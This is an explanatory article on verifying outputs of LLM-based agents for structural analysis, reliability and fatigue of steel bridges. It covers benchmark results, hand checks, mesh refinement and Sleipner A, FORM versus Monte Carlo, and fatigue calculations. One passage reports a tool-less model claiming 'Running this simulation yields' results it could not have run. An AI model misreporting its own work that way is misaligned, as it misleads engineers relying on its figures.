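Results for structures look much better. A University of Miami group has tested three systems on the same 20 flat frames, running each frame ten times. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (October 2025) introduced the frames and a system whose agents work in sequence. In *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (March 2026), some agents work in parallel, and ordinary code checks for duplicate or unconnected parts. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) extended this work to two commercial programs, SAP2000 and ETABS.

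| System | OpenSees | SAP2000 | ETABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in sequence, October 2025 | 91% | not tested | not tested |
| Agents in parallel, March 2026 | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Three programs, April 2026 | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 on its own | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro on its own | 79% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2's OpenSees scripts ran in 51% of attempts but were correct in only 18%, so a third of its attempts ran but gave wrong results. Every Gemini 3 Pro script that ran gave the correct forces. Gemini's failures in SAP2000 and ETABS were easy to notice because those programs could not import its files.

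The averages above 90% apply to a narrow family of problems. All 20 frames are rectangular, with the same type of supports, pattern of loads and material behaviour, and the analysis is linear and static. The researchers also wrote rules for each of the five situations that come up when adding a storey to such a frame. The March system did handle descriptions that three architecture students wrote in their own words, getting all ten runs right for each. On three larger frames it scored 90%, 100% and 80%. These results don't show how it would handle a bridge with worn bearings and a partly rusted flange.

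### Checks that take minutes

Engineers checked finite element models long before language models existed, and formal standards for verification and validation cover most of the checks below. The checks are in rough order from least to most effort.

The first is units. Storing a unit with every number, as with the corrosion depths, prevents mix-ups but won't catch a wrong value in the right unit, like the 14.6 metres per second. The total weight is a useful extra test. The steel in the uncorroded 20-metre girder weighs about 4.7 tonnes, so if the software reports 4.7 kilograms, somebody has mixed up the units.

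Next, the engineer can draw the model from the solver's own input, with dimensions, supports and loads. Some of GPT-5.2's wrong frames had a beam running straight across a bay that should have been lower, or members joining the supports along the ground, which anyone would see in a drawing. Other errors would look fine unless the drawing also showed the numbers, such as floor levels. In one test with a single Llama model doing all the work, the storeys were meant to be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres high, but the upper three floors ended up at 13, 16 and 18 metres instead of 12, 14 and 15.

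The third check is that the supports push up with the same total force as the loads push down. A solver ensures this for whatever loads are in the model, so the engineer has to compare the reactions with a total worked out separately. In another of the March tests, the load agent left out the load on a 6-metre beam that should have carried 10 kN per metre, so the reactions would come out 60 kN short. This check would miss the error in the frame with the wrong floor levels, because the reactions there would still add up correctly.

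A hand calculation goes further. Suppose the rusty girder's neighbour has no corrosion and carries a dead load w of 10 kN per metre, from its own weight and its share of the deck. Its span L is 20 metres, its ends turn freely, E (the stiffness of steel) is 200,000 N/mm², and I is 5.21 × 10⁹ mm⁴ as before. Then:

- each reaction is wL/2 = 100 kN
- the moment at mid-span is wL²/8 = 500 kN·m
- the deflection at mid-span is 5wL⁴/384EI = 20 mm.

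With 2,000 kN·m from the 400 kN truck, the total moment is 2,500 kN·m, just under the girder's capacity of 2,600.

The next two structural models each contain one deliberate error. In the first, the language model treats both ends as fixed supports. In the second, it misses a maintenance record of 50 mm of new asphalt, which adds 3 kN per metre to the load.

| | Hand calculation | Model with fixed ends | Model without the new asphalt | Real girder with the new asphalt |
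|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reactions together | 200 kN | 200 kN | 200 kN | 260 kN |
| Moment at mid-span | 500 kN·m | 167 kN·m | 500 kN·m | 650 kN·m |
| Deflection at mid-span | 20 mm | 4 mm | 20 mm | 26 mm |

The fixed ends don't show up in the reactions, but they change the moment by a factor of three and the deflection by a factor of five. No line of the check catches the missing asphalt, because the engineer took the 10 kN per metre from the same input file as the solver. With the asphalt, the total moment is 2,650 kN·m and the girder fails. To catch the omission, the engineer would have to work out the load separately too, from the maintenance log or the road surface.

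Checking symmetry takes almost no extra work once the analysis has run. The girder and its dead load are symmetric, so the two reactions should be equal. If the language model had fixed only one end, the reactions would be 125 and 75 kN, which would reveal the error. But it fixed both ends, so the reactions are equal and this check doesn't detect the error.

### Mesh refinement and the Sleipner A platform

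In mesh refinement, the engineer makes the elements smaller, runs the model again and checks how much the results change. If a stress changes by 10%, the first mesh was too coarse. This detects only errors that come from dividing the structure into elements. The model of the girder with fixed ends would still converge to 4 mm, even though its supports are wrong.

Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, is the standard example of the damage a poor mesh can cause. On 23 August 1991, contractors were lowering its concrete base into a fjord near Stavanger in preparation for fitting the deck when a wall cracked and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank in 18 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the loss was about $700 million.

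The base was a cluster of 24 large cells with small triangular gaps, called tricells, between them. The tricells were open at the top and full of seawater, so their walls had to withstand the pressure. Such a wall behaves roughly like a beam under a uniform load. The shear force, which pushes one part of the wall to slide past the next, is largest at the wall's ends, where it equals wL/2, like the girder's reactions.

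*The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, calculates this shear exactly by hand, using only statics and symmetry. Its numbers imply a wall about 5 metres across. Under the pressure of 65 metres of water, at which the wall failed, the shear would have been about 1.6 million newtons per metre of height, or the weight of about 160 tonnes. The designers' finite element analysis underestimated the shear by 43% according to Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, 45% according to NAFEMS and 47% according to an online summary of the investigation by SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that advised the platform's owner.

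The designers had modelled the whole base at once, which on the computers of the time meant a coarse mesh, and some of the elements were skewed. With a similarly distorted mesh, NAFEMS got a shear at the end of the wall that was 62% away from the correct value. The result also depends on how the engineer calculates the shear from the model's output. On a mesh of regular elements, the forces at the nodes gave the exact shear however coarse the mesh was. Adding up the stresses across the end of the wall still left a spread of about 20% on the finest mesh, so refining the mesh might not have been enough by itself to get the correct shear.

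The estimate of the wall's strength contained a second error. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that the design rules predicted failure at 120 metres of water. Norwegian Contractors, the builder, later confirmed the cause by testing eight full-scale sections, according to *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Industriminne Draugen, 2018).

Collins and colleagues conclude that engineers should always do simple hand calculations, even for complex structures. The builders of the replacement designed it by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era, and had built most of it before the new computer results arrived.

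Wackers, who studies technology and society, warns against hindsight and argues that no one could have recognised an error while the work was going on. Reviewers did question the skewed elements at the time. Consultants checked them and proposed corrections to some, but the team judged that the skewed elements in the tricells did not matter. These were 13 and 26 degrees out of square, and the team's handbook reported good results up to 45 degrees.

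That point is fair for the skewed elements but less so for the shear, which anyone could have checked on that wall with wL/2. But nobody had a reason to pick that wall. The software searched several thousand locations under several hundred load cases for critical ones that engineers would then check by hand. The shear forces it calculated were too low, so it didn't select the ends of the tricell walls, and a very formal quality assurance process missed them too. The same could easily happen if an agent chooses which results an engineer looks at, so the engineer should choose at least some of them without its help.

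### Known benchmarks and the Fuzhou system

Another check is to run the software on a problem with a known answer. This tests the solver and the code around it, and it also shows how fine a mesh a given type of element needs. The check can't reveal a mistake in the model of a particular bridge.

A system from Fuzhou University in China, which designs beams, trusses and frames, has such tests built in. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, published it in August. It has three layers of checks:

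- Ten standard problems test the calculation code. Results for simple beams must be within 1% of the textbook formula, and results for continuous beams, trusses and frames within 2–3% of reference values, mostly from separate Ansys models. All ten pass.
- Before each analysis, the software confirms that the model has nodes, at least one fixed support direction and a load. It then draws the structure and waits for the user to confirm it.
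- After the analysis, the software compares stresses and deflections with limits from the design code, such as a deflection of at most 1/250 of the span for a simple beam.

If the design breaks a limit, the system reports which one and by how much, and the language model changes the design. This can go on for up to ten rounds. A second loop then tries to improve designs that already comply.

The team ran 44 cases ten times each. Without the loops, 56.8% of the designs complied with the code, whether a language model answered a single prompt, used the tools as one agent or worked as five agents. With the loops, 98.6% complied, and the designs used 5.8% less material. About six of the 440 runs still failed, all of them frames, and the system marked those as failures instead of passing them on.

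This is good evidence that feedback from a solver works better than adding more agents. But compliance with a design code does not prove that the language model has modelled the right structure, because the code check uses stresses and deflections from the structural model. For example, the corroded girder can resist 1,900 kN·m, but the truck and the dead load of 10 kN per metre produce a real moment of 2,500 kN·m. If the structural model has fixed ends, it gives a maximum moment of 1,333 kN·m, and the girder complies comfortably.

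The second layer would also miss this error, since a girder with fixed ends has at least one fixed support direction. The drawing is the only safeguard, and it works only if someone checks it. In the 44-case tests, a script answered the system's questions with default choices, so the 98.6% figure doesn't show whether users would notice a wrong support.

A designer can make a new beam deeper until it complies, but the dimensions of an existing girder are fixed. If somebody used the same loop to assess an existing bridge, the language model could only remove a violation by changing something it should leave alone. Luo and colleagues built their system for new structures and don't suggest using it this way, but it would be an easy mistake to make.

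### A second model in another solver

A separate model in different software can catch nearly all the errors described so far, including wrong supports and forgotten loads, if someone builds it from the original documents. Investigators found out how far off the shear forces for Sleipner A were when SINTEF recalculated the structure in other software. However, the second engineer may need as long as the first.

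A second structural model is an independent check only if it starts from the drawings and the inspection report, preferably read by a different person. The April system from Miami writes scripts for OpenSees, SAP2000 and ETABS in about two minutes, and Geng and colleagues suggest comparing the three results to gain confidence. However, all three scripts come from one file in which the language model has already recorded the nodes, supports and loads. If it misread a storey height, all three models will have the same wrong height and their results will agree almost perfectly. The comparison does catch mistakes in translating the file into each program's format, but those are a small part of what can go wrong.

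### Load tests, and why several models fit

The most expensive check is a load test, in which engineers park trucks of known weight on the bridge and measure how far it bends and how much the steel stretches. None of the other checks can show that the model represents the real structure, so a load test can be well worth the cost for important decisions.

A load test would also fail to show that the asphalt is missing from the model, because the sensors measure only the change when the truck arrives, and the asphalt is already there. The test load also stays well below what would break the bridge, so the test gives information about stiffness and only indirectly about strength.

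Matching the test does not prove that the model is right, either. Suppose a 100 kN truck stops at the middle of a girder, which carries it alone, and the girder bends by 16 mm. An uncorroded girder whose ends turn freely would bend by exactly that much, according to the formula PL³/48EI, where P is the weight of the truck. If the lower flange has lost 11.4 mm of thickness to rust along its whole length, the formula gives 19.7 mm, so the test rules out this rust only if the ends do turn freely. Old bearings often seize up, and if they resist the turning of the girder's ends with a moment of 63 kN·m, the rusty girder also bends by 16 mm.

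A sound girder on free bearings and a rusty girder on stiff bearings both fit the measurement, but they lead to opposite decisions. Under the dead load and the 400 kN truck, the sound girder has a moment of 2,500 kN·m and a capacity of 2,600 kN·m, so it passes. The rusty girder's stiff bearings reduce its moment to about 2,250 kN·m, but its capacity is only 1,900 kN·m, so it fails.

One measurement cannot determine two unknowns. A real bridge has many more unknowns, such as the stiffness of the concrete deck and the way the girders share the load. Model updating will usually find a combination of values that fits the measurements. An agent that reports a close match after updating has found one such combination, but there may be others that it never tried.

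More measurements help if they are in the right places. A sensor for the rotation of the girder's ends would show 2.4 thousandths of a radian for the sound girder and 2.2 for the rusty one, a rather small difference. A strain gauge next to the bearing would work better, because it would read almost nothing if the bearing is free and about 40 millionths if it is stiff. An engineer can find the best location before the test by running both models and checking where their predictions differ most. If nobody can fit a gauge there, the safe course is to keep both models and base the decision on the more pessimistic one.

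## Is a failure probability sound because a tested solver computed it?

The checks so far treated the girder's resistance R and the load effect S as known numbers. A reliability analysis instead gives each uncertain quantity a probability distribution and calculates the probability that g = R − S is zero or negative. A well-tested solver will do that calculation as instructed, but the failure probability can still be badly wrong if the language model picks an unsuitable method or describes the wrong problem.

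### The failure probability of the girder

Let x stand for all the uncertain quantities together, and f(x) for their joint probability density, which describes how likely each combination of values is. The failure probability is the integral of this density over every combination that causes failure:

Pf = ∫ f(x) dx, over all x with g(x) ≤ 0.

Engineers usually convert the failure probability Pf to the reliability index β = −Φ⁻¹(Pf), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A β of 2 corresponds to a failure probability of 2.3%, a β of 3 to 0.13%, and a β of 3.8 to 0.007%.

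This example uses illustrative distributions for the uncorroded 20-metre girder. Its capacity R is normally distributed with a mean of 2,600 kN·m and a standard deviation of 180 kN·m. The largest bending moment in a year, S, is independent of R and also normal, with a mean of 1,700 kN·m and a standard deviation of 240 kN·m. (The 2,500 kN·m used in the earlier checks is now exceeded in only about one year in 2,300.) The margin R − S then has a mean of 900 kN·m and a standard deviation of √(180² + 240²) = 300 kN·m. The girder fails when the margin drops below zero, which is three standard deviations below the mean, so the reliability index β is 3.0 and the failure probability Pf is 0.13% per year.

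This doesn't mean that one in every 740 such girders collapses each year. The preface to the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) model code, which is widely used for such analyses, treats these probabilities as degrees of belief. They depend on what the analyst knows and are at best estimates of real frequencies.

### FORM, and when a flat surface is a bad substitute

The girder was easy because g is a simple difference and both distributions are normal. Most real problems have no such shortcut, and many engineers use the first-order reliability method (FORM) instead. It works in three steps:

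1. Convert every uncertain quantity into a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Search the surface g = 0 for the point closest to the origin. This is the design point, the most likely combination of values that causes failure.
3. Replace the surface with a flat one that touches it at the design point. The distance from the origin is β, and Pf is approximately Φ(−β).

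At the girder's design point, the capacity is 1.8 standard deviations below its mean and the moment is 2.4 standard deviations above its mean, so both equal 2,276 kN·m. The distance is √(1.8² + 2.4²) = 3.0, the same β as before. FORM is exact here because the surface is flat.

The first-order reliability method (FORM) is quick, and language models can program it. In *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), ChatGPT wrote FORM code that needed six iterations in one example and seven in another. According to the paper, FORM is less accurate when the limit-state surface curves strongly near the design point or when there are several design points.

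The first-order reliability method (FORM) can overestimate or underestimate the failure probability. For a wavy limit state in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022), FORM gives a failure probability of 6.29 × 10⁻⁶ when the correct value is 1.217 × 10⁻⁶. This is five times too high, which errs on the safe side. For a 50-variable problem in *Can Large Language Models Find the Design Point* (Jafari-Asl, Novák and colleagues, 2026), FORM gives a reliability index β of about 3.6 when the correct value is 2.86, which makes failure look roughly 12 times less likely than it is.

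Jafari-Asl and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write the code that searches for the design point. On this problem the code evaluated the limit-state function g only 200 times, compared with 5,772 for the quickest of five established search methods. But all six methods had the same error in the reliability index β, 0.72. The paper attributes the error to inaccurate numerical gradients. That seems wrong, because the 50 variables are identical and symmetry lets us work out the design point by hand, which gives a β of about 3.6. The searches found the right point, and the error came from approximating the failure surface as flat. An engineer who saw six methods agree would probably have trusted the result.

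JCSS's *Annex C* considers FORM adequate for a wide range of problems but notes that the method has no error estimate except in a few special cases. The annex recommends simulation as a check, particularly if there might be several design points.

### Monte Carlo simulation and rare failures

Monte Carlo simulation draws N random combinations from the distributions, evaluates g for each and counts the failures. The estimate of Pf is the number of failures divided by N. The shape of the limit state doesn't matter, and the sampling error is easy to derive. Each sample fails with probability Pf, so the number of failures has a mean of N·Pf and a standard deviation of √(N·Pf·(1 − Pf)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error:

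√((1 − Pf) / (N·Pf)).

For rare failures, this error is close to one over the square root of the expected number of failures, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent rule that a probability near 10⁻ʳ needs 10ʳ⁺² samples. At a β of 3.8, that is about 1.4 million samples. They take seconds to compute if g is a formula, but more than two and a half years if each one needs a one-minute finite element run. With only 1,000 samples, there would most likely be no failures, and a careless report could give the failure probability as zero.

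Other methods concentrate the samples where failures happen. Importance sampling draws samples around a likely failure point, often the FORM design point, and weights each one to correct for the shifted sampling. Subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It keeps the 10% of samples closest to failure, generates new samples around them, and repeats. Five steps reach a probability of 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵.

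In subset simulation, the samples closest to failure at an early step may lead away from the region that contributes most to the failure probability. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) warns that subset simulation can miss whole failure regions and so underestimate the probability. In an example in *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022), a run finds some failures and stops normally, but it never explores the most likely ones and severely underestimates the probability. The estimates from 100 runs of that example fell into two clusters. Repeating a run with different random numbers can therefore expose the problem, unless every run misses the same region. According to *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017), the hardest part is usually knowing whether such a problem exists.

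Solver libraries are easier to test. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, ran a blind challenge in 2019 with 27 problems, described in *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021). The nine research groups could submit points and get back values of g, but could not see the formulas. The organisers have since published the formulas and reference solutions, according to the Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Results* page, so anyone can run a library against them. A good score would show that the library works on those problems, but not that an agent will choose the right method from it for the next bridge.

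### Five agents and a solver

In *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (July 2026), Jeon, Lee and colleagues tested how well a language model makes that choice. Their system has five agents. One directs each request, one extracts the variables and the limit state from the user's description, one picks the type of method, one writes code that calls the solver, and one explains the result. Each agent passes on its work in a fixed format with required fields. A conventional program runs the code and reads off β and Pf, so no language model produces those two numbers.

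The system pauses for user input at up to four points. The user may need to supply missing information, confirm the type of method, and, for rare failures, choose which advanced method to use. After a FORM analysis, the user can also choose to refine the result.

The team tested the system on 20 problems with 2 to 30 variables, and its median error in Pf was 3.8%. One of the system's own language models, answering the same problems without any tools, had a median error of 76.6%. The error was above 50% on 2 problems for the system and on 12 for the model alone. On one rare-failure problem, the model's answer was too low by a factor of more than 10,000. On another, its answer included the phrase "Running this simulation yields the following approximate values", although it could not run anything.

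The 3.8% error is about as low as this test could measure, since the reference values have sampling errors of 2% to 5%. It may also slightly understate the system's error, because the system and the references used the same random seed and could share some sampling error where both ran Monte Carlo.

These results support separating language from computation, as *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* does for beams. However, the baseline was weak. Jeon and colleagues used small open-weight models (Gemma 4) and switched off step-by-step reasoning for the direct answers. A more informative comparison would have used a current frontier model with access to Python, which would very likely write and run a simulation.

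The separation also leaves the choice of method to the language model. The planning agent, fine-tuned on 150 made-up examples, picked the reference category in 65% of cases. The same model without fine-tuning picked it in 40%, and a larger untuned model in 50%, though 20 problems are too few to establish the difference. Both untuned models chose FORM for most problems, even though their instructions listed the situations in which FORM fails. Wrongly choosing FORM is the more dangerous mistake, because using it on a strongly curved limit state can give a wrong answer that looks fine, while simulating a problem that FORM could have solved only wastes computer time.

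### The bridge girder that passed

Problem 16 involved a bridge girder under correlated loads. The planning agent chose the first-order reliability method (FORM), the code ran, and the solver returned a result. The reference result came from a Monte Carlo simulation with 30,000 samples.

| | System (FORM) | Reference (Monte Carlo) |
|---|---|---|
| β | 3.03 | 2.00 |
| Pf | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² |
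| Failures expected in 30,000 samples | 36 | 690 |
| Decision if the owner requires β ≥ 3.0 | Passes | Fails |

The system understated the failure probability by a factor of about 19. If the threshold were 3.0, for example, an owner who relied on the system's result would leave the girder alone, even though the reference result would justify a restriction, strengthening or at least a closer look.

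Sampling error can't explain the difference. The error formula gives √(0.977/690) = 3.8% for the reference, which matches the published figure. If the system's 1.2 × 10⁻³ were correct, the same simulation would have produced about 36 failures, give or take 6, instead of 690. Even 1,000 samples would have been enough to show the difference, with about 23 failures expected under the reference probability and about one under the system's.

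JCSS's *Reliability* chapter says an approximate method should not overestimate the reliability index β by more than 5% of the target level. For a target of 3.0, the limit is 0.15, but the overestimate here was 1.03. The chapter also says engineers should justify their choice of method, for example by using a second one.

On this problem, the language model's direct answer without tools was closer to the reference than the system's answer. That was probably luck, but it shows the limit of the rule that only a solver may produce numbers. The rule guarantees that 3.03 came from a solver, and a second run would give 3.03 again, but neither fact shows that 3.03 is correct.

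After a FORM analysis, the system offers either a curved approximation at the design point or importance sampling around it. Jeon and colleagues point out that the user therefore need not accept a questionable result, but they did not test this step in the benchmark. Both options start from FORM's design point, so they could miss failures elsewhere. A user would also need a reason to accept the offer. In the published example, a column, the write-up includes a warning that FORM "may be slightly inaccurate". The error in β was only 0.014, and a user who gets used to that warning would have no reason to take it more seriously for the girder.

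For a problem like this one, the software could run both FORM and Monte Carlo every time and flag any disagreement, because all 20 limit states are formulas. The agent doesn't need to choose between them. Choosing the right method in advance matters mainly when each evaluation of g needs a slow finite element run, which the system can't handle yet.

### What a second method cannot catch

FORM and Monte Carlo use the same distributions, correlations and g, so if one of these is wrong, both methods will give the same wrong answer. The table uses the 20-metre girder again, for which both methods give a β of 3.0, and corrects one mistake at a time.

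| What the analysis got wrong | β after correction | Pf after correction |
|---|---|---|
| The yearly maximum moment follows a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and spread, not a normal one | 2.45 | 0.72% |
| Two equally variable loads make up the moment, and they have a correlation of 0.5, not 0 | 2.6 | 0.45% |
| The limit state leaves out the new asphalt, which adds 150 kN·m | 2.5 | 0.62% |
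| The owner's target applies to 50 years, not to one | 1.7 | 4.7% |

(The last row assumes that the loads vary independently from year to year and that the girder doesn't corrode.)

Two distributions can fit the same measurements equally well and still give very different failure probabilities, because failure happens in the tails, where there are hardly any data. For example, very high values are more likely under a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest value in a period, than under a normal distribution. When two distributions fit equally well, JCSS recommends choosing the one that gives the lower reliability. It also suggests lognormal distributions for many material properties and Gumbel distributions for the largest loads. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), from the European Commission's research centre (JRC), summarises published models for loads, materials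 and the errors of calculation methods. In Jeon and colleagues' system, the user supplies the distributions. An agent that proposes them itself should name a published source or a data set for each one, and an engineer should rerun the analysis with the most plausible alternative.

Test data need the same care. Lang (2025), in *EN 1990-2 'Eurocode'*, works through a concrete floor beam from the 1940s that has to resist 223 kN·m. With a steel strength of 180 N/mm², assumed from prior information, its resistance is only 152 kN·m. Four tests gave strengths of 301 to 312 N/mm², but all four specimens came from a single bar. Lang therefore combined the results with prior knowledge, which raised the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from 1% to 8%. The resistance was then 233 kN·m, so the beam passed. An agent that fitted a distribution to the four readings alone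 would get about 289 kN·m from the same formula, because it would treat one bar as representative of all the bars.

**Correlation.** Two loads are correlated if they tend to be high at the same time, for instance because the same quarry sends heavy trucks along both lanes. An empty correlation table may mean that somebody checked and found no correlation, or that nobody checked. The engineer can list the pairs of loads that share a cause and rerun the analysis with a plausible correlation for each. If β falls below the threshold, the next step is to measure the correlation, using weigh-in-motion data for traffic loads.

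The engineer can test the limit state by putting the design point's values into a separate structural model, built from the original documents, and checking whether the girder is just at the point of failure. In the example, the analysis left out the asphalt and has a moment of 2,276 kN·m. A separate model that includes the asphalt would give 2,426 kN·m, which would reveal the omission. The design point should also make physical sense. If it needs a truck heavier than any that could fit on the span, something is wrong with the load model.

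A limit state can also be correct but incomplete, because a girder that is safe in bending may fail in shear or buckle. If either of two failures would bring it down, the total failure probability lies between the larger of their two probabilities and the sum. Jeon and colleagues' system handles one limit state at a time, so someone else has to consider the others. To account for error in the structural model itself, JCSS adds another random variable, defined as the actual value divided by the predicted one.

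**Sensitivity.** FORM also shows how much each variable contributes to the uncertainty. For the girder, the load accounts for 64% and the capacity for 36%. Halving the standard deviation of the load would raise β from 3.0 to 4.2, while halving that of the capacity would raise it only to 3.5, so measuring the traffic would help more than testing the steel. JCSS lists a sensitivity study among the main steps of an analysis and calls for it before any decision is made. These percentages cover only the variables in the model, so they leave out the forgotten asphalt. The engineer also has to vary the assumptions that the model doesn't treat as variables.

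### Which target, and over how many years

A β means little unless the period it covers is stated. Lang's example uses a target of 3.8 over a remaining life of 50 years, which would correspond to about 4.7 for a single year if the years were independent. JCSS's *Target Reliability* chapter gives one-year targets from 3.1 to 4.7, depending on the consequences of failure and the cost of making the structure safer. Main bridges are in the class with the most serious consequences, where targets run from 3.7 to 4.7. The chapter adds that targets for existing structures should usually be lower, because strengthening an old bridge costs more than designing a new one to be stronger. Europe has a separate standard for assessing existing structures, EN 1990-2, which came out in March 2026 according to LNEC, Portugal's civil engineering laboratory.

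Language models can easily mix up these periods. In the column example, Jeon and colleagues' system compares a β of 2.66 with the Eurocode's 50-year target of 3.8. But the user never said whether the load was the largest in one year or in 50, and the system did not prompt for this. Its format for describing a problem has no field for the period, and the target comes from preset values and the language model's judgement. The simplest remedy is to require a period for every load and every target, and to have conventional code block the comparison if the periods differ.

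The JCSS targets don't cover failures caused by human error, and neither does a computed Pf. Suppose one analysis in 100 misses corrosion as deep as in the earlier example, which cut the girder's capacity to 1,900 kN·m. The real β of such a girder is 0.67, and its failure probability is 25% per year. Averaged over all 100 analyses, this mistake adds 0.25% per year to the failure probability, which is 250 times a target of 10⁻⁵.

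## How is a fatigue life checked?

The failure probabilities above concern one exceptionally heavy load, but millions of ordinary trucks can also crack a steel bridge. A fatigue calculation uses the traffic, the stresses and the type of weld to estimate how many years the weld will last. The arithmetic is short, but the result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the real stress is 10% higher than calculated, the weld's life is about a quarter shorter.

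### Stress ranges, cycles and damage

Fatigue cracks usually start at welds, which contain small flaws and concentrate stress. They grow because of the stress range Δσ, the difference between the highest and lowest stress as a truck passes. For welded steel, the constant stress from the bridge's own weight hardly matters. The forgotten asphalt that made the girder fail its strength check would therefore barely change the girder's fatigue life.

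Stress records from real traffic are irregular, so engineers break them down into cycles, usually by rainflow counting. Suppose a truck with two groups of axles raises the stress from 0 to 40 MPa (1 MPa is 1 N/mm²), lets it drop to 20 MPa, raises it to 60 MPa and then leaves the bridge. Rainflow counting gives one cycle of 60 MPa for the whole crossing and one of 20 MPa for the dip. A simpler method counts every rise or fall as half a cycle, which gives half-cycles of 40, 20, 40 and 60 MPa. If damage grows with the cube of the stress range, the simpler method gives 21% less damage than rainflow counting.

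Engineers then need to know how many cycles the weld can take. They get this from an S–N curve, which plots stress range against the number of cycles to failure in tests. In EN 1993-1-9, the Eurocode part on fatigue of steel structures, each type of weld has a detail category Δσc, the stress range in MPa that it can withstand for two million cycles. At other stress ranges the number of cycles is

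N = 2 × 10⁶ (Δσc/Δσ)^m,

where m is usually 3 for the larger ranges. Miner's rule combines cycles of different sizes into one damage sum,

D = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of cycles at one stress range and Nᵢ is the number the weld could take at that range alone. The calculated life ends when D reaches 1. The rule takes no account of the order of the loads, and *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025), which uses it for aircraft, acknowledges that it simplifies how loads interact.

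American rules from AASHTO, the association of state transport departments, have the same structure. *Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas* (2025) covers the formula in the 2011 evaluation manual, an edition that AASHTO has since replaced:

Y = R_R A / (365 n T (R_s Δσ)³).

Here Y is the life in years, A is a constant for the type of weld, n is the number of cycles per truck, T is the average number of trucks a day in one lane, and R_R and R_s are safety factors. A is in ksi³, and 1 ksi is 6.9 MPa, so entering the stress in MPa makes the calculated life 328 times too short. That error is easy to notice. Using today's truck count for T is a less obvious error, because T is an average over the whole life of the bridge. If truck traffic has grown by 3% a year for 40 years, the average so far is about 60% of today's count.

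The report of an analysis should also name the edition of the code, because a language model that has seen several editions could easily take a category from one and a curve from another. According to the *Eurocode 3* page of BSI, the British standards body, the first-generation Eurocodes apply in the UK until 30 March 2028 unless the relevant authority specifies otherwise. The second-generation fatigue part is already on sale, and BSI's *BS EN 1993-1-9:2025/A1 Eurocode 3*, a draft from May 2026, would amend it. The numbers below follow the first generation.

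### A life of 47 years, or 16

Suppose the uncorroded 20-metre girder has a small plate welded lengthwise onto its lower flange at mid-span. A typical heavy truck puts 125 kN on this girder, which gives a moment of 625 kN·m and a stress range of 60 MPa at the weld. Each year, 100,000 such trucks cross the bridge. If the plate is at most 50 mm long, the detail category is 80, so the fatigue life is N = 2 × 10⁶ × (80/60)³ = 4.74 million cycles, or about 47 years, before applying partial (safety) factors.

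| Case | Detail category | Stress range | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| As calculated | 80 | 60 MPa | 47 years |
| The plate is really over 100 mm long | 56 | 60 MPa | 16 years |
| The stress range is really 11% higher | 80 | 66.7 MPa | 35 years |
| Both | 56 | 66.7 MPa | 12 years |
| The flange has lost 11.4 mm, as in the misread report | 80 | 82 MPa | 18 years |

Trucks just 11% heavier than assumed would raise the stress by 11%, and so would about 4 mm of rust. The 18 years in the last row is probably too optimistic, because rust also leaves pits where cracks start easily. According to the German standards body DIN's *Eurocode 3* summary of the 2025 edition, EN 1993-1-9 applies only to structures with sufficient corrosion protection and regular maintenance, but nothing in the formula would stop an agent from using it on a badly rusted flange.

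An error in the stress causes a larger error in the life because the formula raises the stress to the power m. For small errors, the percentage error in the life is about m times the percentage error in the stress. The exponent also changes along the curve. For category 80, m is 3 down to 59 MPa and 5 between 59 and 32 MPa, and cycles below 32 MPa do no damage. An 11% rise in stress shortens the life by 27% if m is 3 and by 41% if m is 5. The effect can be larger for aluminium. *EN 1999-1-3* (Lukić and Skejić, 2025) lists values of m up to 7 for the upper part of the curve, and if m is 7, the same rise shortens the life by more than half.

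The fatigue limit is 59 MPa. If every cycle stays below it, the calculated life is infinite, so an analysis that gave a stress range of 58 MPa instead of 60 could imply that the weld will never crack. The model with wrongly fixed ends would halve the stress range to 30 MPa, with the same result.

An error in one dimension can greatly change a calculated fatigue life. In Wilke (2026), *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Claude Opus 4.6 agents analysed a steel shelf bracket from a single photograph and read its thickness as 2.5 mm instead of 3.0 mm. Bending stress is inversely proportional to the square of the thickness, so this error alone made the stress 44% too high. Wilke did not calculate a fatigue life, but for an S-N curve with m = 3, the thickness error would have reduced it to about a third of the correct value. The agents also read the bracket's arm as 17% too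 short, which would have cancelled part of the error by luck.

### Judgements a language model may make

| Judgement | Possible mistake | Effect in the example | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail category | Taking a long plate for a short one | 47 years instead of 16 | Compare the actual weld with the drawing in the code |
| Hot spot location (where the crack will start) | Checking this weld when another one is worse | The shorter life goes unreported | Measure strains at several welds and inspect them for cracks |
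| Traffic spectrum | Assuming trucks that are 10% too light | 47 years instead of 35 | Use weigh-in-motion data |
| Filtering of strain data | Smoothing a tenth off every peak | Infinite life instead of 47 years | Count the cycles again from the raw record |
| Cycles below the fatigue limit | Ignoring 400,000 lighter trucks a year at 40 MPa | 47 years instead of 31 | Recalculate by hand, then calculate the crack growth |

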